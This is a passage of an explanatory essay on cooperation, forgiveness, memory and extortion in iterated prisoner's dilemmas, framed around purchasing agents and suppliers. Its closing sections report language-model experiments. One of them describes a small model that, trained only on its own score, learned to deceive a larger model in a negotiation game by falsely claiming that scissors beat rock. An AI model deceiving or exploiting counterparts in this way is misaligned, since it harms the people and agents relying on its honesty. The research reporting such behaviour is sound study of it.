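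### Generous tit-for-tat

An agent that sees only one round can't know whether a defection is the first or the fifth, so it can be lenient only by chance. Generous tit-for-tat does this. It always cooperates after the partner has cooperated, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability g. The standard value is

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

The first term ensures that a partner doesn't benefit, on average, from a single defection. The defection gains it T − R. In the next round it is punished with probability 1 − g, and if it cooperates while being punished, it gets S instead of R. The expected loss is at least as large as the gain if g is no more than 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this limit is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3.

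The second term covers a partner that defects in every round. That partner gets T when the agent forgives and P otherwise, and its average payoff must not exceed the R it could get by cooperating. Here the limit is 2/4, or 1/2. The smaller of the two values is 1/3, and *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues, 2011) also uses 1/3. In the donation game both terms equal 1 − c/b, the same limit that Glynatsi and colleagues' formula gives for a window of one round.

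The formula assumes the game never ends. If each round is followed by another with probability w, the first limit drops to 1 − (T − R)/(w(R − S)). At w = 0.9 the agent can forgive about 26% of defections, and at w = 2/3 it can forgive none.

Two generous players recover from mistakes quickly. The partner answers an accidental defection with probability 2/3, the first player answers that answer with probability 2/3, and so on. One mistake therefore leads to 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …, or 3 defections on average, counting the mistake itself. With errors in 1% of moves, about 3% of all moves are defections. For an exact figure, let x be the share of moves that are cooperative. A player cooperates with probability 0.99 after a cooperative move by its partner, and with probability 1/3 × 0.99 + 2/3 × 0.01, about 0.337, after a defection. So

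x = 0.99x + 0.337(1 − x)

which gives x = 0.971. The players earn 2.97 per round, compared with 2.25 for ordinary tit-for-tat. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, this ability to stop a chain of retaliation makes generous tit-for-tat more stable than the strict version when moves are noisy.

A partner that always defects can exploit this generosity. It gets 2.33 per round from a generous player, whereas strict tit-for-tat would hold it to 1 after the opening round. That is still less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, but the generous player keeps losing out for as long as the relationship lasts.

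### Misplayed and misread moves

The mistakes discussed so far are execution errors, in which a player does something it did not intend. If a buyer pays late by mistake, both sides see that the payment was late. In a perception error, the buyer pays on time but the supplier's agent records the payment as late, and from then on the two sides have different records of their history. Theorists often leave out perception errors. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016), for example, assumes that players sometimes make the wrong move but always know their payoffs.

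Contrite tit-for-tat works very well as long as both sides see the same history. It gives each player a good or bad standing. A player falls into bad standing by defecting on a partner in good standing, and regains good standing by cooperating. A player following the strategy defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. In the example, the buyer's accidental defection in round 2 puts it in bad standing. In round 3 the supplier punishes the buyer by defecting, while the buyer cooperates. The punishment does not put the supplier in bad standing, so the buyer does not retaliate, and both cooperate again from round 4.

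Suppose the buyer pays on time in round 2, but the supplier misreads the payment as late. The supplier defects in round 3, believing it is entitled to. The buyer knows it did nothing wrong, so it sees the defection as unprovoked and punishes it in round 4. The supplier thinks the late payment has already been dealt with, so it sees the buyer's punishment as a new offence and punishes that in round 5. Each is convinced that the other defected first, and they keep alternating defections as strict tit-for-tat players do.

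Stevens and colleagues used a simpler version of contrite tit-for-tat that escapes this. When its partner defects, their player checks whether it had itself defected on a cooperating partner two rounds ago. If so, it cooperates, even if its earlier defection was justified. The supplier in the example would then cooperate in round 5 and end the quarrel. But a partner can exploit this rule by defecting every other round. Every second defection goes unpunished because the player is making up for having punished the previous one. The partner earns 3.25 per round on average, slightly more than it would by cooperating.

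Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from either kind of error if both players use it. After a misplayed move in round 2, both defect in round 3 and cooperate in round 4. If the supplier instead misreads a cooperative move in round 2, it defects alone in round 3. Both players see this mismatch, so both defect in round 4 and cooperate in round 5. The false belief affects only one move, and after that the players react to what actually happened.

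The next table shows how many defections result from a single error when both players use the same rule and make no further errors. The totals include the misplayed move, and the version of contrite tit-for-tat is the one with standing.

| Strategy | After one misplayed move | After one misread move |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | No end | No end |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 on average | 2 on average |
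| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | No end |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 | 0 |

Misreading is a much bigger problem when it is frequent. Stevens and colleagues asked 216 people in Berlin to recall whether each of several simulated partners had cooperated last time. They got about 10% of answers wrong with 5 partners, 23% with 10 and 24% with 15, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A single intervening encounter with another partner doubled the error rate. Participants remembered defections no better than cooperative acts.

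The researchers then simulated 99 players who used nine strategies and, at these rates, misremembered cooperation as defection or the reverse. "Always defect" took over in 83% of the runs and grim trigger in the rest, and players cooperated in only about 6% of interactions. With the lower error rates of people who tracked five partners, cooperation was still only 13%. This was a hard test, because each pair met for only ten rounds and many of the starting players defected or chose at random. An agent with a table of dated deliveries should make errors much less than 10% of the time, though an agent that works from summaries of summaries might not.

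### What people do when mistakes happen

Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so a typical game lasted about eight rounds. The computer flipped each intended move with a known probability, which was 1/8 in the main sessions. It told players when it had flipped their own move but not when it had flipped their partner's, so nobody could tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. The ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, varied between sessions:

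| b/c | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Leniency here is how often players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection. Forgiveness is how often players who had started punishing cooperated again in the next round. At a ratio of 1.5, no cooperative equilibrium exists, and players were right to be harsh.

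People were more lenient when they knew that accidents could happen. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, they let a first defection pass 42% of the time with no imposed errors, 77% with an error rate of 1/16 and 66% with 1/8. Many wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt once and started defecting only after the partner had defected two or three times.

To do that, they had to look back more than one round. An estimated 65% of players in the noisy games used strategies that did, compared with 28% in games without noise. Players who remembered only one round could have behaved similarly by forgiving defections at random, as generous tit-for-tat does, but a first test suggested that this explained only a minority of the leniency. At ratios of 2 and 2.5 and this level of noise, no equilibrium with one-round memory supports cooperation, yet people cooperated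 about half the time or more.

Leniency also helped. At b/c = 4, tit-for-two-tats scored an expected 29.7 points per game against the strategies that people used. Strict tit-for-tat scored 29.0, win-stay, lose-shift 25.4, grim trigger 24.0 and "always defect" 21.0. The gap between the first two is small, so most of the advantage over grim trigger came from being willing to cooperate again after a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift did badly because nearly a quarter of the players always defected, and it tries cooperating again after every round of mutual defection. The researchers found no sign that anyone used it.

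The *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* page in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful. The result supports a memory of two or three rounds. It provides little evidence about longer memories, because eight-round games are too short for anyone to use them.

An earlier experiment produced different results for win-stay, lose-shift. Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play either continuously or with a turn at the card-matching game Memory after each round. Most who played continuously used strategies like win-stay, lose-shift, and the rest used generous tit-for-tat. The card game made generous tit-for-tat more common. Students who still used the more complex strategies did better in the prisoner's dilemma but worse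 at the card game. People with less memory to spare therefore seem to have relied on a rule that needs less memory and forgives at random.

The classification is open to doubt. Win-stay, lose-shift requires players to cooperate after mutual defection, but players in a 1996 study by the same two researchers rarely did. Fudenberg and colleagues, who point this out, think those players were closer to some form of grim trigger.

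The card game also required players to hold old cards in mind, take in new ones and switch between tasks. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (Soutschek and Schubert, 2015) separated these demands. In the first experiment, 19 people played against a computer that copied their last move 80% of the time. When they also had to compare each new letter on a screen with the one before, they stopped adjusting to what the computer had done and cooperated more often after it had defected. In a second experiment with 15 people, holding six digits in mind instead of one made no detectable difference. Both samples are small, but people in the first experiment let defections pass, apparently because they had lost track of them.

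In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (2021), Ma, Zhang and colleagues varied how many past rounds players could see. They put 368 students in Beijing into groups of eight for 150 rounds, with a new anonymous partner from the group each round. The screen showed players the last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 rounds they had played with that partner, and because they could not recognise anyone, this was all they knew about the partner. Cooperation fell to about 10% without any history. With some history it ended above 50%, and it was highest, at about 60%, with two rounds.

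Ma and colleagues found that seeing more past rounds could either help or hurt cooperation. Players who saw a longer run of mutual cooperation were less likely to break it. But seeing a defection reduced cooperation by more than seeing a cooperative move raised it, and players who saw only defection found it harder to start cooperating again if they saw two or more rounds rather than one.

Liu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that an excessively long memory makes people hold grudges, which seems too strong. The longest memory in the experiment was four rounds. Two rounds did significantly better than zero or four, but the reported tests don't show that two did significantly better than one or three. The prediction that cooperation would keep falling with longer histories comes from a model fitted to these five conditions. The experiment also had no imposed errors, so players had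 less reason than those at Harvard to give anyone the benefit of the doubt.

### Is forgetting a cheap substitute for forgiving?

Results like these suggest an argument for giving agents short memories. Liu and colleagues make part of it when they contrast people, who keep a sparse and compressed version of the past and so can move on, with language models that read a complete transcript. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

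1. Some of the defections on record were accidents, and the partner would cooperate if given the chance.
2. An agent that can see an old defection tends to keep acting on it.
3. The continued punishment costs more than it achieves.
4. Forgiving requires a judgment about each case, whereas deleting old entries requires only a timer.
5. An agent that can't see a defection will cooperate.
6. So deleting old entries gives most of the benefit of forgiving with much less effort.

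In one case, forgetting is a perfect substitute for forgiveness. Suppose a tit-for-tat player loses each record with probability 1/3 and cooperates whenever it finds no record. It then cooperates after a third of all defections and after every cooperative move, so it plays exactly like generous tit-for-tat and gets the same 97% cooperation with a copy of itself.

A timer works differently, however, because it deletes the oldest entries, and a retaliation spiral depends on the newest. The two tit-for-tat players at the start of this section already delete everything older than one round. The fifth premise fails for them because there is always a recent defection on record. Deleting by age helps only if the agent would otherwise punish old offences, as grim trigger and all-or-none strategies with long windows do.

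The fifth premise also depends on what the agent does when it finds no record. If it treats unknown partners with suspicion, losing a good supplier's record does harm, and losing a bad supplier's record doesn't help because the agent will still be suspicious of that supplier.

The second and third premises don't hold for every agent, either. An agent with a counting strategy can remember a late delivery for a year and hardly act on it, so the continued punishment does little harm. The fourth premise also overstates the effort of forgiving, since generous tit-for-tat requires only a random number and tit-for-two-tats requires only one more round of history.

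The main objection is that an agent needs a record to be lenient, because it can't tell an accident from a pattern without one. Suppose an honest supplier is late 2% of the time by accident, and a supplier that cuts corners is late 10% of the time. If a buyer sees only the latest delivery and it was late, the evidence is 5 to 1 that the supplier cuts corners. If the buyer can also see that the other 51 deliveries were punctual, the evidence is about 15 to 1 that the supplier is honest. With five late deliveries out of 52, it would be about 57 to 1 that the supplier cuts corners. At these rates it takes about 19 punctual deliveries to outweigh one late one, so a buyer that remembers only the last ten deliveries would still suspect an honest supplier if one of them was late.

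A record also lets an agent be lenient at less risk. The forgetful tit-for-tat player keeps cooperating a third of the time with a partner that always defects. Tit-for-two-tats cooperates with that partner for two rounds and then stops, and at a 1% error rate it cooperates with a copy of itself about 99% of the time. However, it never punishes a partner that defects every other round, and that partner earns an average of 4 points per round. A buyer with a record of ten deliveries from such a supplier would see that five were late, far too many to be accidental.

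## Who can exploit an agent with a short or a long memory

A supplier that is late with every second delivery earns an average of 4 per round against a buyer playing tit-for-two-tats, which never punishes it. The buyer alternates between earning 0 and 3, an average of 1.5.

The buyer loses this much because its leniency is predictable. Suppose an agent lets its partner defect in a fraction f of all rounds and reliably punishes any defection beyond that. A partner that uses the whole allowance earns 3 + 2f per round and leaves the agent 3 − 3f. Tit-for-two-tats lets its partner defect in half of all rounds. A longer memory makes this worse if the agent uses it to wait for a longer run of defections before punishing. An agent that punishes only after ten defections in a row lets its partner defect in nine of every ten rounds, so the partner can earn 4.8 per round and leave the agent 0.3.

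Ten rounds of memory protect the agent much better if it counts defections instead. Take an honest supplier that is late 2% of the time by accident, and set the allowance so that this supplier rarely exceeds it:

| Deliveries on record | Late ones allowed | Chance that the honest supplier is over the limit | An exploiter earns | The buyer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.04% | 4.00 | 1.50 |
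| 10 | 1 | 1.6% | 3.20 | 2.70 |
| 52 | 3 | 2.0% | 3.12 | 2.83 |

With a longer record, the buyer can set a tighter limit without punishing many accidents. It can also make its tolerance unpredictable. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, forgives a third of defections at random. A supplier that defects every other round against this strategy averages exactly 3 per round, the same as it would get by cooperating, so it has no reason to cheat. If it did so anyway, it would still reduce the buyer's average to 2.17.

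### How one player can force an unequal split

Some partners can exploit an agent without relying on its leniency. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called strategies that do this "zero-determinant".

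Call the players X and Y, and suppose both use memory-one strategies, p for X and q for Y. Each round ends in one of four states, CC, CD, DC or DD, where the first letter is X's move. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one, which makes the game a Markov chain. After CC, for example, both cooperate again with probability p_CC × q_CC. Over a long game, the shares of rounds spent in the four states settle at fixed values v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD. The average payoffs follow from these shares:

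s_X = 3v_CC + 0v_CD + 5v_DC + 1v_DD

s_Y = 3v_CC + 5v_CD + 0v_DC + 1v_DD

Both are weighted sums of the four shares. Press and Dyson showed that any such sum is proportional to a determinant, a number that one calculates from a square table, here with four rows and four columns. A determinant is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. The last column of this table holds the weights. Another column depends only on Y's strategy, and another only on X's:

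(p_CC − 1, p_CD − 1, p_DC, p_DD)

X can therefore try to choose its four probabilities so that this column is a multiple of

α × (X's payoffs) + β × (Y's payoffs) + γ

If X manages this, the determinant with these weights is zero, and so

α s_X + β s_Y + γ = 0

The condition does not depend on Y's strategy, so Y cannot break the relation. The only restriction on X is that its four probabilities must all lie between 0 and 1, which rules out some relations. For instance, X can fix Y's average payoff at any value from 1 to 3, but it cannot fix its own.

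A simpler proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) shows why this works. The four entries in X's column are changes in X's probability of cooperating. After CC, X has just cooperated and will do so again with probability p_CC, a change of p_CC − 1. After DC, X has just defected and will now cooperate with probability p_DC, a change of p_DC. X's cooperation rate cannot keep rising or falling, so over a long game these changes average to zero. If X makes each change proportional to some combination of that round's payoffs, that combination must also average to zero.

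An extorter chooses the combination (s_X − 1) − 3(s_Y − 1). Since 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, setting this to zero means that X's surplus over mutual defection is three times Y's. In Press and Dyson's example, each change is 1/26 of the combination:

| Last round (X, Y) | X's surplus − 3 × Y's surplus | Change in X's cooperation | X cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
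| C, D | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the hinge supplier plays the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) and the furniture maker pays promptly every time. The supplier switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26, so on average it cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, about 3.73, and the furniture maker averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11, about 1.91. Their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91.

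A buyer that fights back lowers both sides' payoffs. If it always defects, it and the supplier each get 1. Tit-for-tat leads to the same result because it forces the two payoffs to be equal, while the supplier forces its own surplus to be three times the buyer's. Both conditions can hold only if neither side has a surplus. With win-stay, lose-shift, the buyer gets 1.45 and the supplier gets 2.36. No strategy gets the buyer more than 1.91.

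An extorter can demand only so much, however, because a larger factor gives the victim less reason to cooperate. With a factor of 2 instead of 3, the best payoffs are 3.50 for the extorter and 2.25 for the victim, and with a factor of 10 they are 4.13 and 1.31. As the factor grows, the victim's payoff approaches 1, which the victim could get by always defecting.

A partner that learns from its results is especially easy to exploit. Press and Dyson simulated a partner that kept making small changes to its strategy that raised its own payoff, and matched it with an extorter using a factor of 5. In every run, the extorter ended up with its maximum payoff of 3.94, while the partner got 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens, but a purchasing agent might well be exploited in the same way if its developers keep adjusting it to do slightly better with the same supplier.

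### Why a longer memory does not break the hold

Press and Dyson proved that the buyer can't escape exploitation by studying the supplier's whole record. Suppose the supplier looks back only one round and never changes its rule, and the two repeat the same game indefinitely. Then for every strategy the buyer could use, however far back it looks, some strategy that looks back only one round would give both players the same average payoffs.

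To find that strategy, one would check how often Y cooperated in the rounds that followed CC. If Y cooperated in 90% of them, however complicated its reasons, the strategy can simply cooperate after CC with a probability of 90%. The same goes for the other three states. X sees only the last round, so it responds to Y's moves in the same way whether Y based them on a year of records or chose them at random. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion of the paper on the website Edge, Press credits the economist Drew Fudenberg with the shorter explanation that a player has a reason to consult the past only if its opponent's moves depend on the past too.

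Press and Dyson also proved that Y cannot break the linear relation by switching to a new strategy every round. They conclude that the player who remembers less "in effect sets the rules of the game".

This conclusion is narrower than it may seem, because the memory-one replacement is different for each partner. Against a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating, tit-for-two-tats never punishes, so its replacement is "always cooperate". Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-two-tats soon starts defecting and never stops, so its replacement is "always defect". An agent could use the right replacement from the start only if it already knew which partner it had, and one round is not enough to find out. Press and Dyson note that Y would have to play or simulate the game long enough to work out the probabilities.

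### What a longer memory is still good for

A record helps the buyer recognise an extorter. The supplier in the example delivers late in about 36% of rounds, or three or four times in ten, even though the buyer always pays on time. An honest supplier that is late 2% of the time would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being late three or more times in ten rounds.

Recognising the extorter helps the buyer only if it has a better option than continuing to cooperate. If another supplier would cooperate fully, switching raises the buyer's payoff from 1.91 to 3. If only one firm makes the hinge and that firm's rule really is fixed, recognising the extorter doesn't help, because defecting would lower the buyer's payoff from 1.91 to 1.

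If the supplier can change its rule, the buyer may be able to bargain. Press and Dyson compare this case to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. While the buyer defects to get better terms, it loses 0.91 points per round and the supplier loses 2.73. Over ten rounds the buyer loses about 9 points, which it would recover in about nine rounds if the supplier then cooperated fully. But the supplier has to notice that the buyer is holding out for better terms, which it can't do with only one round of memory. The buyer also needs a long enough record to see whether the terms have improved.

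A short memory can therefore be an advantage in bargaining, because partners can't change an agent's behavior with punishments it won't remember. Press and Dyson advise a player whose partner only adapts to set an extortionate strategy and leave it alone. But if the partner also refuses to give in, both get 1 per round indefinitely, and the agent with the short memory can't tell that its plan has failed.

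### Extortion in populations

An extorter does badly when it meets others like itself. If each of two players insists on three times the other's surplus, neither can have any, so both get 1. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, showed how much this matters once successful strategies spread. Their main example is the strategy (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds any partner to an average of exactly 2. That includes a copy of itself:

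| | Against the fixed-payoff strategy | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed-payoff strategy earns | 2 | 2.45 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift earns | 2 | 3 |

The fixed-payoff strategy beats win-stay, lose-shift in every match between them, by 2.45 to 2. But win-stay, lose-shift earns 3 when it plays against itself, and in Adami and Hintze's calculations it drove the fixed-payoff strategy to extinction, whatever share of the population each started with.

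The fixed-payoff strategy does better if its users can recognise each other and cooperate among themselves. They then take over a population of constant defectors once they make up more than 20% of it. If the defectors also learn to recognise and cooperate with each other, the threshold rises to 69%. Players can recognise each other by a label, which others can copy, or by their moves, which takes more than one round of memory. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, compared 164 strategies and found that long-memory players did better in populations than many strategies that excel in two-player contests. Some strategies they trained developed "handshakes", opening moves that identify them to copies of themselves. Press and Dyson's equivalence result does not cover this advantage of a long memory, because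 it concerns one match against one fixed opponent.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that natural selection favoured extortion only in very small populations, of up to about ten players with the parameters they used. In larger populations, extorters mainly helped other strategies spread. They could replace constant defectors by chance, since each does equally well against the other. Win-stay, lose-shift could then replace the extorters. Extortion could succeed when the two sides came from separate populations, as buyers and sellers do, because extorters then never met each other. If one side also adapted more slowly, it learned to extort the other, and in one example it took more than 90% of the surplus. A firm that seldom updates its agent could conceivably gain in this way from partners that update theirs every week.

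The zero-determinant strategies that succeed in larger populations are generous. They tie the players' payoffs to mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection, so the player using one takes the larger share of any shortfall below 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. A formula that the mathematician Mike Shulman derived in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) gives the strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) when the generous player's shortfall is set to twice its partner's. The partner has no reason to defect against this strategy. If it always defects, it gets 1.89, which is 1.11 less than it would get from mutual cooperation, and the generous player gets 0.78, which is 2.22 less.

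In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) worked out how generous a player can be without being replaced. In the donation game, when payoff differences only weakly affect which strategies spread, a generous strategy resists replacement by any other as long as its own shortfall is at most about twice its partner's. The exact limit is 1.97 for a population of 100. When they let all memory-one strategies evolve, populations spent over 100 times longer near these generous strategies than expected by chance, except when the populations were very small.

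Shulman describes an earlier tournament by Stewart and Plotkin in which the two strategies that won the most matches scored the fewest points. "Always defect" came first in matches won and last in total points, and an extorter with a factor of 2 came second in matches won and second to last in points. The generous version finished about one percentage point ahead of generous tit-for-tat. An agent's developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about it depending on whether they compare its profit with its partner's or with what other agents earn.

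### How people respond to extortion

Press and Dyson's victim gives in because it cares only about its own payoff, but people often don't behave that way. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extorters outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than the generous partners did, because participants refused to cooperate fully with them. Refusing cost the participants money, though less than it cost the extorters.

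Extortion pays under some conditions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, report that it can do better than generosity. In an experiment by D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

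Unequal power also helps extorters. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* compares extorters and non-extorters among players in a stronger position. In the treatment where players could be replaced, extorters earned 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while non-extorters and their partners each earned 22.1. A firm that is the only supplier of a hinge has this kind of power over its buyers.

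Punishing an extorter does not always change its behaviour. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes 49-round games with a €10 bonus for competitive play. Partners of extorters often defected, at a cost to themselves, but the extorters were no more cooperative in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. Without the bonus, the extorters would have earned less than generous players. A sales agent has a similar incentive if its developers reward it for beating its counterpart instead of for total profit.

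### Strategies that are both partner and rival

Ideally, an agent would cooperate fully with a copy of itself, recover from mistakes, and never let anyone do better than it does. The first two requirements describe a partner strategy in a noisy game, and the third describes a rival strategy. Murase and Baek call strategies that meet all three requirements friendly rivals. No strategy that remembers only one round can be a friendly rival.

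For rules with no randomness, we can see why by elimination. A rival must defect after CD, or a partner that always defects could exploit it in every round. It must also defect after DD, or the same partner could exploit it every other round. To cooperate with its own copy, it must cooperate after CC. Only its response to DC remains open. If it cooperates after DC, it is tit-for-tat, and two copies will keep retaliating against each other after a mistake. If it defects, it is grim trigger, which never recovers from a mistake.

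The difficulty is that CD can mean two things. The partner may have attacked without cause, in which case the agent should punish it, or the partner may be punishing the agent for its own earlier mistake, in which case the agent should accept this. A second round of memory can tell them apart. The tit-for-tat variant that Yi, Baek and Choi propose in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* uses it in this way. A player normally copies its partner's last move. After noticing a mistake of its own, it does the opposite of its partner's last move until mutual cooperation returns or the partner has defected alone twice in a row. If the buyer makes a mistake in round 2 and both sides use this rule, the game continues as follows:

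| Round | Buyer | Supplier | Payoffs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both are cooperating |
| 2 | D | C | 5, 0 | The buyer makes a mistake |
| 3 | D | D | 1, 1 | The buyer does the opposite of C; the supplier copies D |
| 4 | C | D | 0, 5 | The buyer does the opposite of D; the supplier copies D |
| 5 | C | C | 3, 3 | The buyer does the opposite of D; the supplier copies C |

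Over rounds 2 to 4 each player earns 6 points, so the buyer gives back what it gained from its mistake. If the supplier tried to keep earning 5 points a round, the buyer would go back to plain tit-for-tat after two rounds.

Such strategies are rare. Murase and Baek found that these strategies need at least four remembered moves in all, for example each player's last two. About 8 of the 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies qualify. A well-known example with three rounds of memory is CAPRI, which Murase and Baek introduced in 2020. Its name comes from its rules: cooperate, accept punishment, punish, recover cooperation, and defect in all other cases. In their later paper, they note that it greatly outperformed memory-one strategies in a simulation.

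Such a rule requires an agent to log its own moves, as the all-or-none strategies do, and it works only if both sides have the same record, as with contrite tit-for-tat. When the records agree, remembering two or three rounds is enough to prevent both endless retaliation and steady exploitation, at least by this measure. A longer record is more useful for deciding whether to keep dealing with the partner.

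### Language models as victims and exploiters

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models treat extorters differently from generous partners. The models played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four zero-determinant opponents, two extortionate and two generous. The stronger extorter forces an extortion factor of 3, like the one in the worked example, but reacts twice as sharply. The models saw the full history of the current game.

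The first result column below shows how much more often each model cooperated with generous partners than with extorters. The second shows how much less often it cooperated after a partner exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Both are in percentage points. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, while instruction-tuned models answer more directly.

| Model | Released | Type | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after exploitation |
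|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | Reasoning | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2025 | Reasoning | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2025 | Reasoning | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2025 | Instruction-tuned | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | Instruction-tuned | −12 | −28 |

The instruction-tuned models hardly distinguished the two kinds of partner, and Llama cooperated somewhat more with the extorters. Two of the three reasoning models distinguished them, but the third, Olmo, did not, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. These models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and one to two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current frontier models.

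A model can score high in this test and still earn a low payoff. Under extortion, the reasoning models' results clustered near mutual defection, at about 1 point per round. Against the stronger extorter, a player that always cooperated would earn about 55 points in 30 rounds, while one that always defected would earn 30. The opponents' strategies were fixed and the models could not leave, so refusing to cooperate could not win them better terms. Refusing might make sense with a partner that can change or be replaced. The instructions also gave the exact number of rounds, which in theory is a reason to defect throughout.

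An agent can read a record and still miss what matters in it, as Qwen's written reasoning shows. In round 14 of one game, Qwen estimated from the history that its partner cooperated about half the time, calculated that defecting would earn 3 points on average and cooperating only 1.5, and defected. The estimate left out how the partner responded to Qwen's own moves, which is the only thing that distinguishes an extorter from a generous partner. A stored summary such as "cooperates about half the time" would leave out the same information.

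Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. The gap between the two kinds of partner rose from 53 to 80 points for Qwen but barely changed for Llama. They tested the reminder only on these two models.

The opponents in these games never learned. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied an opponent that does. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025 that stayed fixed and ran with low reasoning effort. The two models played a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, each player gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. Both do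 best over time if they tell the truth and let the player who values the coins more have them.

After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap between their rewards widened. In one trick, the small model claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and the large model accepted this. The result held on average over three training runs. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small 2025 model also on low reasoning effort, showed a similar pattern. The training rewarded the small model only for its own score, and nobody had instructed it to deceive.

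Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen agent with a method called Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how an agent's actions affect its opponent's results. The agent learned to behave much like tit-for-tat, punishing greedy proposals and returning to cooperation when its partner did. When they froze this agent and trained a new opponent against it, the opponent learned to cooperate because no other strategy gave it better results. However, two of the method's eight training runs ended in greedy play.

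Press and Dyson's extorter is a fixed player that exploits a learning one, whereas here the learning player does the exploiting. The outcome depends on which response to the fixed player's rule is most profitable. That response is to give in to an extorter, but it was to lie to GPT-OSS-120B and to cooperate with the reciprocating agent. A developer can look for the most profitable response before release by training an opponent against the agent, as Piche and colleagues did. This would test exploitability better than measuring the length of the agent's memory.

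Training also gave the opponent a kind of memory, because its weights stored the lessons of many earlier games, while the fixed model learned nothing from one game to the next. If a hundred furniture makers use the same purchasing agent, a supplier can learn from one of them how many late deliveries the agent tolerates and then use that number with the other ninety-nine. Each of those buyers may have a complete record of its own dealings with the supplier and still not see how the supplier found the limit.

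## How language models respond to a partner's defection

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are written rules, so anyone can work out how they respond to a late delivery. Researchers have to test a language model to find out how it responds to a defection, because it has no such rule.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner 0. One partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every later round. It still did not return to cooperation when the researchers relabelled the options, changed the story around the game or made the games longer.

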